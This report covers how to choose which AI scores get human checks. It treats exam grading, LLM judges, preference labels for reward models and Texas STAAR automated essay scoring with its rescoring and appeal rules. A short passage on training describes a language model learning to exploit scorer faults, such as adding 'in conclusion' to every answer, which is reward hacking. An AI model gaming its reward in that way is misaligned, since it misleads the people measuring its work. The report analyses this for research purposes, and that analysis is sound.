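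With 1,200 checks, the best probabilities give a margin of 2.05 points, compared with 2.10 for equal probabilities and the same estimator. Targeting barely helps because the levels are too similar. If the machine were instead wrong on 1% of 4,800 easy answers and 50% of 1,200 hard ones, the best probabilities would reduce the margin with 400 checks from 2.3 points to 1.7. Equal probabilities would need about 720 checks to reach the same margin.

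Targeting can also make an estimate worse. If the AI's confidence is high on answers it gets wrong, examiners will rarely check those answers, and the few errors they find will have very large weights. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, showed this with survey data on a presidential candidate's approval rate. They trained the prediction model on very little data, so its uncertainty values were poor, and targeted selection gave less precise estimates than random selection.

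Their remedy is to mix the two sets of probabilities:

*π* = (1 − *ρ*) × targeted probability + *ρ* × equal probability

The method estimates the variance for different values of *ρ* and picks the best, allowing for errors in the estimate. In large samples, the result is never less precise than either pure strategy if the method finds the best *ρ*. On the survey data, it beat both. The best mixture can be mostly random. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) that mixed equal-probability sampling with uncertainty sampling, the median best share of equal-probability sampling was 75%.

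### How much targeting has improved estimates

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues tested the approach in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2025) on three collections of texts that people had already labelled: 5,480 online requests, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles. GPT-4o labelled every text and stated its confidence in each label. The method, called confidence-driven inference, uses the first human labels to estimate how the stated confidence relates to the size of the error, and sets the inclusion probabilities accordingly. It also gives the AI labels less weight in the estimate if they are poor.

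The next table gives the gain in effective sample size with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the estimate was as precise as one from 650 randomly chosen human labels without any AI. The last column shows how often a 90% confidence interval based on AI labels alone contained the right value.

| Quantity estimated | Confidence-driven | Random selection plus AI labels | AI-only intervals that were right |
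|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | +30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "our" on politeness | +319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and agreement that global warming is serious | +103% | +14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% | 90% |

The intervals that used human labels contained the right value at least about 90% of the time. High agreement between AI and human labels on single items doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion about the whole set. The AI labels agreed with humans better on global warming than on the other topics, yet the estimate based on them alone pointed in the wrong direction.

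Some of the advantage over random selection may come from weighting rather than targeting, because the comparison method always gave the AI labels full weight, while the confidence-driven method could reduce it. The last two rows are the most relevant to an exam board that wants an error rate, because they also measure simple shares. In those rows, the confidence-driven method was ahead by only 9 and 3 percentage points.

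Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also take the price of the AI's ratings into account. They ask how often an evaluator should buy an expensive rating in addition to a cheap one. If the chance is the same for every item, the best value is

√( (cheap price / expensive price) × *M* / (*V* − *M*) )

where *M* is the mean squared error of the cheap ratings and *V* is the variance of the expensive ones. If a cheap rating costs 1% of an expensive one, *M* is 0.10 and *V* is 0.25, the evaluator should buy an expensive rating for about 8% of the items. If *M* is close to *V* or above it, the cheap ratings are not worth using.

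In one test, the researchers estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in head-to-head comparisons. To reach a typical error of 5 points, their targeted method needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive ratings alone. The expensive rater was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the saving is not in human time. Most of the saving came from combining cheap and expensive ratings, and targeting added little over giving every comparison the same chance of an expensive rating. Targeting helped more when the researchers kept only the easiest and hardest quarters of the comparisons, as the theory predicts. Its advantage was again small on a dataset with human labels. A version given the true errors often did much better, so poor uncertainty estimates were limiting the method.

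A board can use confidence even more simply, by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and drawing a random sample from each. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 80.54% were right. They simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. When each group's sample was proportional to its size, the estimated share of right answers had a typical error of 2.46 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, and it would take about 250 checks to reach 2.46.

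Taking the same number of answers from each group was much worse than proportional sampling, with a typical error of 4.56 points, because it used most of the checks on small groups that hardly affect the overall figure. The best possible allocation, which requires knowing the right answers in advance, had a typical error of 2.41 points. Proportional sampling is therefore nearly as good as any more elaborate method here, and it doesn't require calibrated confidence.

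Replacing the human auditor with an LLM judge rarely saves human work, because people must first measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones, and 80% of all answers, the tested model's accuracy is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 80%. Small errors in the measured rates become larger when divided by the gap of 0.50. Even under ideal conditions, only six of 56 pairs of judge and tested model would have needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as the direct audit.

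### Checks for choosing between systems

A board can often identify the best of several AI graders with fewer human checks than it needs to measure each one. One examiner's mark can be used to score every grader that has graded the same answer. Ao and colleagues include this saving in their method. They look at the automatic scores before deciding whether a human check is worth its price, and they give every output a minimum chance of review. If that minimum is 5%, no correction can count more than 20 times.

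Their confidence intervals also stay valid if the board looks at the results after every check and stops as soon as one grader is clearly ahead. Ordinary 95% intervals don't allow this, because a board that keeps looking will eventually see a lucky streak.

In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) go further and ask for proof that holds whatever the unchecked answers turn out to be. Suppose two graders give different scores to 500 of the 6,000 answers. After 300 of the 500 are checked, one grader leads by 200. The other can at best tie by winning all 200 that remain, so the board can stop checking.

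Bui and Mai tested this on multiple-choice questions that one AI model had answered and three others had reviewed. The options were to keep the original answers or release one reviewer's answers. Proving that a choice was within 7 correct answers of the best on 700 questions took an average of 599.0 verified answers when questions were selected at random. It took 250.2 when they were selected at random from those with any disagreement, and 222.7 with a method that targeted the closest rivals. Most of the reduction therefore came from skipping questions on which all four models agreed.

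The results also show why a board should test reviewers on actual reviewing. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. When they reviewed another model's answers, 762 of the final answers were correct with Haiku and 813 with GPT-5.4-mini, mainly because Haiku changed more correct answers to wrong ones.

Checking the cases where two systems disagree can show which is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is. In another test, two procedures for reporting errors in electricity forecasts gave the same figure in 43 of 48 reports. Checking the other five showed that both procedures were wrong each time, so they were exactly tied in accuracy. A full recalculation then found that each was right in only 8 of the 48. A board that compares graders this way still needs a random audit before it releases any scores.

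### The second sample in the exam study

Singla and colleagues drew a second sample of 200 to estimate accuracy and QWK after review. They drew whole candidates, with a weight that represents the machine's confidence in each:

weight = (1 − sum of the uncertainties of the candidate's answers)²

They then calculated a 95% confidence interval and presented its lower end as a guarantee. The paper does not describe weighting the results by inverse inclusion probability.

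Without that step, the estimate will be too high if the weights differ much and confident scores are more often right. Suppose the machine's confidence is 0.9 for half of the candidates and 0.5 for the other half, and its global score is right for 95% of the first half and 75% of the second. True accuracy is then 85%. The weights are 0.81 and 0.25, so about 76% of the sample comes from the first half and the plain average is about 90%. The lower end of the interval would typically be 86%, and it would exceed the true accuracy about two times in three, which should happen only rarely if the interval is to serve as a guarantee.

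In the experiment, the missing step may have done almost no harm. Singla and colleagues write that they had normalised the uncertainties, which in their uncertainty sampling means that the values add up to 1 across the whole dataset. With about 1,440 candidates in the test set, an average candidate's uncertainties would then total 0.0007, giving a weight of 0.9986. Even a candidate with five times the average uncertainty would have a weight of 0.993. The second sample would therefore have been practically a random audit, with similar precision.

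The choice of squared confidence also seems to rest on a misreading. Singla and colleagues attribute it to *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020), a paper about finding database records that match a condition. That paper bases selection probabilities on the square root of the score, which makes them less uneven, while squaring has the opposite effect. It also weights every sampled record to correct for its chance of selection, and adds 10% uniform sampling in case the scores are unreliable. A board that wants to use the exam study's method should either restore these steps or draw the 200 candidates at random.

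### Splitting the budget or drawing once

The board can divide its 1,200 checks between a targeted list and a random audit, or it can use one weighted draw for both purposes. For the three-level exam, the options compare as follows:

| Plan | Errors found | Margin for the machine's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 random checks | 300 | ±2.2 points |
| One draw, half random and half uncertainty-weighted | 337 | ±2.1 points |
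| One uncertainty-weighted draw | 374 | ±2.2 points |
| 1,000 from the top of the ranking, then 200 at random from the rest | 444 | ±4.7 points |
| 1,200 from the top of the ranking | 480 | No valid estimate |

(The margins for the weighted draws assume that the estimator uses each level's past accuracy as its prediction.)

Compared with purely random checks, the weighted draw finds 74 more errors with almost no loss of precision. Splitting the budget finds another 70 but doubles the margin of error to 4.7 points. That may be precise enough if the board only needs to know that accuracy hasn't collapsed, in which case the split is the better plan. The single weighted draw is better if the board has to show a regulator that accuracy is above a set limit.

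The split is also easier to run and explain. The random part needs no recorded probabilities, and the board can use it to answer other questions, such as how accurate the scores are for one group of candidates. With a weighted draw, every such analysis needs the weights, and a mistake in recording them affects all the results. The half-and-half draw limits the damage from bad confidence values because every answer keeps at least a 10% chance of being checked, so no error can count more than ten times.

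### Confident errors and drift

Random audits correct fewer errors than targeted reviews, but they can catch high-confidence errors that targeted reviews leave out. Suppose a new fault affects 60 of the 6,000 answers, all with high confidence. A random audit of 200 answers has an 87% chance of including at least one affected answer. If the fault affects only six answers, the chance falls to 18%, so random audits are much better at finding common faults than rare ones.

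Regular audits can show drift, a change in accuracy over time. Singla and colleagues argue that past results can't guarantee future performance because the candidates and their answers keep changing. The error rate on a targeted list is a poor warning sign because the list always contains the most doubtful answers, so its error rate can stay the same while the machine gets worse on other answers. Many programmes therefore keep a permanent random sample, such as the 10% that Texas uses in its state tests.

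However, small audits reliably detect only large changes. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85% between two audits of 200 answers, the difference will be statistically significant only about a third of the time. A fall to 80% would be significant about four times in five. Comparing each new audit with the average of many earlier ones raises the chance of detecting the smaller fall to about one in two.

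The board can also use the random marks to keep the human-machine agreement matrix up to date. It can add them without weighting, because answers with the same machine score are equally likely to be selected in a random sample. Marks from reward sampling need weighting first, because an answer's chance of selection depends on the candidate's other scores.

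## Choosing human checks when the scores train a model

Developers also use AI scores as labels to train language models. Correcting one of these labels can change how the trained model answers many other questions, whereas correcting an exam score helps one candidate. Here too, people can check only some of the labels, but the rule for choosing checks that fixes the most labels may not produce the best model.

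### From a preference label to a training signal

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Suppose a language model writes two summaries of a forum post, A and B, and a person or an AI judge picks A. Developers collect thousands of such labels and use them to train a reward model, a program that gives any response a number for its quality. The usual method assumes that

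probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, the reward model gives A an 88% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted chance that the labelled winners win. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. (These rewards are unrelated to the expected reward in reward sampling.) Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

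For maths problems, a program can compare the final answer with an answer key and give a reward of 1 or 0. In one popular method, the model answers each problem several times, and each answer gets a training signal called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to a problem get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

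### Why training changes the value of a check

A wrong label can change the reward model more than a correct one. The strength of each adjustment is 1 minus the probability the model gave the labelled winner. If the model already scores A 2 points above B, a label for A has a strength of 0.12, while a mistaken label for B has a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much. Correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh one such mistake, but not if the AI judge makes the same mistake on all of them.

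Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. Random errors mostly slow learning. If a checker randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers earn a reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 10%. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so theory predicts that the model learns at roughly 70% of the normal speed. With limited training, random errors can also lower the final accuracy. Errors that the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous because they can stop progress or make training collapse, even if they are rare at first. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also found, in controlled experiments, that consistent errors can do much more harm than random ones.

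Suppose an exam board's automated scoring system scores any answer containing "in conclusion" one level too high. If 30 of the 6,000 answers contain the phrase, the fault affects 30 scores. But a language model trained on scores from the same system could learn to put the phrase in every answer. Checking one of those 30 scores is therefore much more useful in training than in the exam, provided the correction teaches the scoring system to stop rewarding the phrase.

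### Finding labels that the reward model disputes

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find labels that an AI judge probably got wrong. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini first labels every pair of responses, and the researchers train a reward model on these labels. They then use the reward model to score both responses in each pair and subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. A large positive difference means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned, while a small or negative difference means the label may be wrong.

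The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative differences, and people check the doubtful pairs next to them in the ranking. A new reward model then trains on the AI labels that seem most reliable and on the human labels, which are repeated four times to give them more weight. The cycle repeats with a new ranking each time.

The tests used two human preference datasets, HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless replies) and TL;DR (summaries of forum posts). The next table shows how often the reward model agreed with the human labels on separate test pairs. In each round, people checked 1% of the full dataset. The "plain" version chose pairs for people to check but did not repeat the human labels or leave out doubtful AI labels.

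| Pairs checked | HH-RLHF, full method | HH-RLHF, plain | TL;DR, full method | TL;DR, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 1% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 74.4% |
| 2% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| 3% | 84.7% | 75.3% | 82.5% | 74.9% |
| 4% | 87.6% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 74.7% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 75.8% | 83.7% | 76.0% |

The full method's gain per round on TL;DR fell from 3.4 points to 0.4, and the plain version hardly improved. The corrected labels had little effect until the researchers gave them more weight and removed many of the doubtful labels around them.

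Much of the method's reported advantage over random checks may come from how it trains on the labels. On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues report 15.9 times as much improvement per human label as with random selection, which implies that random checks added only about 1 point. But the random baseline mixed human labels into the AI labels, apparently without the extra weighting or filtering, and targeted checks without those steps also added only about 1 point.

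The paper's best-known claim is that RLTHF matches full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. Those percentages are of the full dataset, but people checked pairs from only a quarter of it. On HH-RLHF, 6% of 161,000 pairs is about 9,700 checks, or 24% of the 40,000 pairs from which the method chose. The final reward model, which then labelled the whole dataset, was 89.6% accurate on test pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. If the same difference holds for all 161,000 pairs, the 9,700 checks produced about 24,000 additional correct labels, or 2.5 per check, whereas an examiner's check can correct only one score.

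Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the labels. GPT-4o supplied the AI labels. The next table shows how often another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained models' responses to those of a model without preference training.

| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI plus random human checks | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
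| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did at least as well as full human labelling, though with 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. However, the "human" labels had been edited. The researchers had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR. They argue that many of these were mistakes, and a language model trained on the edited labels did perform better. But the edited labels are also easier for a reward model to predict, and making them required a complete set of human labels. A team that hires people to check hard pairs will get noisier answers, so it may need more than 6% or 7%.

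### Sending some comparisons to people and the rest to AI

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a related approach in *Hybrid Preferences*. Their method learns which comparisons to send to people and which to AI. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) also combine human and AI labels for training, and ask whose preferences the labels should represent, since an AI judge may predict some people's choices worse than others'.

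Their rule estimates how far off the AI's prediction is likely to be. Let *p* be the AI's probability that a person prefers response A, and *q* the average probability from three stronger models. The estimated error is

*q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*²

If the AI is undecided, with *p* at 0.5, the estimated error is 0.25 whatever the other models predict. If the AI gives A 90% and the others average 40%, the estimated error is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. This rule therefore checks the confident prediction first because it differs from those of stronger models, whereas uncertainty sampling would start with the undecided case. The rule can also give more weight to people whom the AI represents badly or who belong to a priority group.

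The main experiments used four collections of simulated people, each with a written profile and known preferences. A quality measure compared the predicted probabilities with those preferences, with 100 for perfect labels. The averages with a 20% budget and equal weights were:

| Comparisons checked | Label quality |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6 |
| Random 20% | 85.3 |
| Most uncertain 20% | 86.5 |
| Largest estimated error, 20% | 90.1 |
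| Best possible 20% | 96.6 |

Random checks removed a fifth of the error, matching the straight line for random sampling. Ding and colleagues' rule removed 46%, and it removed more error than the other practical rules at every budget from 1% to 40%.

They then trained language models on the labels, this time giving extra weight to a priority group and to people whom the AI represented badly. The new rule achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement in average preference-prediction accuracy that a complete set of true labels would have produced, compared with 40% to 49% for uncertainty sampling. It did this by correcting less than half of the label error, probably because the models could apply what they learned from the corrected labels to similar cases.

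The differences between rules were also smaller in the trained models than in the labels. The new rule's labels scored more than 3 points higher than those of BAL-PM, the best competing method in the training test, but the trained models differed by only 0.30 to 0.52 points.

### When a model learns from its own majority answers

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied maths models that train without an answer key. Each model answers a problem eight times and treats the most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. When the pseudo-label is wrong, the model is rewarded for repeating the mistake, which makes the mistake more common in the next round. In the experiments, the models improved at first, but then their pseudo-labels became less accurate and training collapsed. Removing the wrong pseudo-labels prevented the collapse.

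Wang and colleagues define the value of a check by how much the true label would change the training signal. They calculate the eight advantages once with the pseudo-label and once with the true label, and take the distance between the two lists:

corrective advantage gap = √( Σ (true advantage − pseudo-label advantage)² )

The next table applies the formula to five possible groups of answers. Uncertainty is their entropy, which increases as the answers vary more.

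| Eight answers from the model | Uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 5 different wrong answers | 1.67 | 0 |
| 5 with one wrong answer, 3 with different wrong answers | 1.07 | 2.83 |
| 5 with one wrong answer, 2 right, 1 with another wrong answer | 0.90 | 5.28 |
| 7 with one wrong answer, 1 right | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| 8 with the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling would check the first problem, where the majority is already right. It would reach the fourth much later, even though its pseudo-label pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction to the true label. In the last group, the model is completely confident and wrong, but all eight answers get the same reward, so the error does no harm in that round.

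Nobody can calculate the gap before seeing the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, estimates it with two small classifiers that learn from the labels collected so far. One classifier picks out the 10% to 25% of maths problems with the most reliable majority answers, and the model trains on those answers as pseudo-labels. The other ranks the remaining problems by their expected gap. The highest-ranked problems, which make up 20% of the full set, get true labels, and CARE drops the rest from training.

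The next table gives the average accuracy of three Qwen3 models on six maths tests, with model sizes in billions of parameters. The true labels came from an answer key instead of human checkers.

| Problems with true labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Most uncertain 20% | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
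| Largest true gap, 20% | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Checking a random 20% of the problems brought almost none of the possible gain, rather than a fifth of it, because the model still trained on wrong pseudo-labels for the other problems. Even choosing by the true gap didn't help the smallest model. CARE did better with estimated gaps, largely because it stopped training on doubtful problems. The other selection rules also improved when the researchers discarded all pseudo-labels and trained only on the labelled problems.

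With a 20% budget, CARE achieved 55% to 88% of the improvement that full labelling gave over no labels. On the smallest model, it matched full labelling with a 40% budget and exceeded it with 80%. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for today's much bigger models.

### Uncertainty and random choice

Choosing by uncertainty has also had mixed results in other training experiments. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with a method that picks prompts by uncertainty and then pairs by the difference between their estimated rewards. AI judges supplied the labels. The method had no consistent advantage over random choice for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. In some runs, though, the method protected one small model, Gemma-2B, from large losses of general ability.

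How much a label teaches the model depends on why the model is uncertain. If two responses are so similar in quality that people would split evenly between them, another label would teach it little. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to exclude such cases in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* by measuring how unfamiliar a pair is compared with the training data. Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger AI judge worked better than sending the same number of pairs chosen at random.

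*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. An exam board would have little reason to check such a clear case, but it can be a good training example. The paper's two methods beat standard rules based on uncertainty and matched or exceeded earlier datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The labels again came from an AI judge instead of people.

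### Why the training curves flatten

The training curves flatten partly because the most harmful errors run out, as they do in the exam curves. They can also flatten while many labels are still wrong, because the model has already learned the pattern. They can even do better than the result for full labelling, which is impossible in an exam where examiners' scores define what is right.

A curve can also flatten because all the labels share the same faults. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human-labelled and AI-generated training data at equal cost. A helpfulness comparison cost about $1.30 with human labels and $0.01 when AI models wrote and labelled it, so $400 bought about 300 human comparisons or 39,000 AI ones. The AI data was better value at small budgets, but most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars. The researchers attribute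 this to the data's quality, since one small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all. Similarly, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found almost no gain from adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a smaller starting set.

Human data did not automatically remove this limit. When Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on a mixture of human and AI comparisons, models trained on the mixture almost always did worse than models trained on the better of the two sources alone. However, they added human comparisons alongside the AI ones rather than having people correct the AI's labels.

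### Reward model gains that do not reach the trained model

A developer who measures only the reward model may keep paying for human checks that no longer improve the language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models on a benchmark and then used them to train language models. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the language model had different base models or training prompts, even if the reward model had a high score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily train better language models.

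One likely reason is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, while training depends on how the reward model scores the language model's own responses, which keep changing. A reward model can rank the benchmark pairs correctly and still have a fault that the language model later learns to exploit.

Even testing the trained model can be misleading if the test uses the same judge as training. When Oh and colleagues used a weak judge, their trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting versions, but accuracy on general tests fell by more than 10 points in some runs. A developer deciding whether to buy more checks should therefore train a model at each of several budgets and test it on tasks that were not used to choose or score the labels.

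## Three selection rules in the Texas state tests

Texas uses all three selection rules in its state school exams, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Since December 2023, a program called the automated scoring engine has been the first to score written answers in English. People then independently score some of these answers, chosen at random or because the engine's score looks doubtful. Since December 2025, people have also rescored essays by students who are one point short of a higher performance level.

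### How an answer reaches a human scorer

According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the engine scored 9,690,388 answers in that spring's reading and language arts tests. Each test, from third to tenth grade, had two short questions and an essay. A short answer could earn one or two points. An essay could earn up to six points for ideas and up to four for conventions such as spelling and grammar.

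The engine automatically gives some answers a zero, such as essays that have fewer than nine words or are mostly copied from the passage, and people do not score these. People score a random sample of about a tenth of the remaining answers. They also score answers that the engine marks with a code for something unusual, such as an essay whose scores from the engine's two internal models differ by more than one point.

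People also score the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence values. A statistical model calculates these values from the engine's outputs to estimate how likely the engine's score is to match the final human score.

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 634,980 | 291,526 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer | 103,508 | 118,963 | 2.3% |
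| Low confidence | 1,056,934 | 531,613 | 16.4% |
| Total | 1,795,422 | 942,102 | 28.2% |

The human scorers did not see the engine's score, and their score became the final one. Two people read most of these essays, and an expert settled any disagreement of more than one point. A quarter of the short answers got a second reading.

Human review of some answers achieved very little. About 65,000 of the unusual answers consisted largely of words absent from the engine's training data, and human scorers gave 97% to 100% of these a zero, depending on the question. The agency has considered no longer sending such answers to people.

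The random sample also can't show how many of the automatic zeros were wrong. About 10% of the essays, or some 320,000, got an automatic zero. The sample contained 9.0% of all essays, which is a tenth of the other 90%, so it appears to have left out all the automatic zeros.

### Why a 10% cutoff sent 16% of the answers

Two successive versions of the engine chose the low-confidence answers, each sending people roughly the tenth of answers it scored with the least confidence. Cambium Assessment, which runs the engine, trained the first version on answers from earlier field tests. A few days after the spring tests ended, it retrained the engine on human scores from the random sample, then scored every answer again.

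The total was 16.4% because the two versions flagged some, but not all, of the same answers. Complete overlap would have given 10%, and no overlap would have given 20%.

The share ranged from 12.0% to 24.3% across the 24 questions and was highest for the seventh-grade essay question. Two versions that each flag a tenth of the answers can flag at most 20% between them, so at least one must have flagged more than a tenth of the answers to that question. Cambium had set the cutoffs on other answers, and the same cutoff can flag a different share of new ones.

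The Texas Education Agency has considered using only the final version to select answers for human scoring. That would probably select too few, because the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires people to score at least 25% of answers. The agency could make up the difference by raising the confidence cutoff, which would correct more errors, or by enlarging the random sample, which would measure the engine's accuracy more precisely.

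### Whether low confidence meant harder answers

The next table shows how often two scorers gave exactly the same score, averaged over the questions in the Texas Education Agency's tables. For essays, the figures compare single readings of ideas or conventions and count each of the engine's two models separately.

| Answers | Random sample, two humans | Random sample, engine and human | Low confidence, two humans | Low confidence, engine and human |
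|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point short answers | 93.9% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Two-point short answers | 75.8% | 78.5% | 69.4% | 60.4% |
| Essays | 66.5% | 68.5% | 54.9% | 53.8% |

The low-confidence answers were harder to score. On two-point questions, the engine's agreement with people was 18 points lower in the low-confidence sample than in the random one. These answers were also harder for people, whose agreement with each other was 6 points lower.

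The random sample provides an estimate of how many disagreements the signal caught. The engine flagged about 19% of the short answers, excluding the random sample and the coded answers. Its scores differed from the human scores on 27.5% of the flagged answers, compared with 12.9% of the random sample. The flagged answers would therefore contain about 40% of all the disagreements, twice as many as a random selection of the same size. The engine and a human would have disagreed on roughly 9.5% of the answers that no human scored.

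When the engine and a human disagree, the engine is not always wrong. If the human score were always right, checking the low-confidence short answers would raise accuracy across all short answers by about 4.5 points. A stricter test compares each score with another human's. In the low-confidence sample, human scores agreed with the other human's 78.9% of the time and engine scores 72.5%. Because only 16% of the answers are low-confidence, this 6.4-point difference would add only about 1 point overall.

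The advantage depended heavily on the question. For one tenth-grade reading question, two humans agreed on 76.6% of the low-confidence answers, while the engine and a human agreed on 59.6%. For a ninth-grade question that asked students to rewrite sentences, the engine agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, even on the low-confidence answers. The agency could probably get more from the same number of checks by setting a different cutoff for each question.

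On low-confidence essays, a single human reading had almost no advantage over a single engine model. The final human score is more reliable than a single reading because it combines two readings, but the engine's final score also combines two models. The published figures can't show which combination is better because no essay had two independent pairs of human readers.

In the random sample, the engine agreed with human scorers slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Replacing its scores there with human scores probably did little for accuracy, so these checks were mainly useful for measuring and retraining the engine. About a quarter of the short answers in the sample had also been used to retrain it, which may make its agreement with human scorers look somewhat too high.

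### Automatic rescoring below a performance level

STAAR places each student at one of four performance levels: Did Not Meet, Approaches, Meets or Masters Grade Level. The upper three count as a pass. In January 2026, the Texas Education Agency (2026) told school districts that, starting with the December 2025 tests, it was automatically rescoring essays when a student's total was within one point of the next level. This implemented a rule in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* (2025), which requires the agency to rescore the writing portion, at no cost to the district, if one more point on it would lift the student to the next level. The law requires this only from the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, which also specifies that people do the rescoring.

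This is reward-based selection, with the performance level as the global score. Earlier wording in the Texas Legislature mentioned a one-point improvement in writing but no performance level. A Senate amendment added that the point must change the student's level.

Suppose the next level starts at 40 points. The rule works as follows:

| Student's total | If the essay gains a point | If the essay loses a point | Automatic rescoring |
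|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Same level | Same level | No |
| 38 | Same level | Same level | No |
| 39 | Higher level | Same level | Yes |
| 40 | Same level | Lower level | No |

Unlike reward sampling, the rule does not account for how likely the essay score is to change. A student with 38 points gets no second reading, although a two-point correction would be enough. Such corrections are fairly common. In the random sample, the engine's score for ideas differed from the final human score by two or more points on about 10% of the essays.

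The rule is also one-sided. A student who has 40 points because the essay score is one point too high keeps the higher level, and no one looks at the essay again. Targeted double scoring in licensing exams, by contrast, can cover both sides of the pass mark.

The engine scores some essays too high and others too low. Among the low-confidence fourth-grade essays, its scores for ideas were on average 0.43 points higher than the human scores. On the ninth-grade essay, its scores for conventions were 0.44 points lower. A one-sided rule therefore leaves many errors near the boundary uncorrected.

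It can also make students' results more accurate but school results less accurate. Suppose 1,000 students have 39 points and 1,000 have 40, and 15% of each group belong on the other side of the boundary. The errors cancel in the total, so the state reports the right number of students at the higher level. If perfect scorers reread the essays of the first group, 150 students rightly move up, but the 150 in the second group who should move down stay where they are. Individual errors fall from 300 to 150, but the reported number at the higher level becomes 150 too high. Texas bases its ratings of schools largely on such results.

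Legislators may still have good reason to prefer this rule if they think errors against students matter more. A student who wrongly fails may have to take a remedial class, while one who wrongly passes may lose much less. The rule would be easier to defend if the school ratings accounted for its effect.

Districts receive the original and new score for every essay rescored under the rule, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports*. As of December 2026, the agency does not appear to have published statewide totals, so the number of students who have moved up a level is unknown.

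### What appeals can and cannot show

Parents and districts can also ask for a human rescore. The agency charges $50 but drops the fee if the score changes, and it never lowers a score on appeal. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives these results:

| Appeals | Submitted | Share with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 | About 43% |
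| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Alpine, a small West Texas district, 2025 | 79 | About 37% |
| All of Texas, 2025, by late July | About 21,600 | About 28% |

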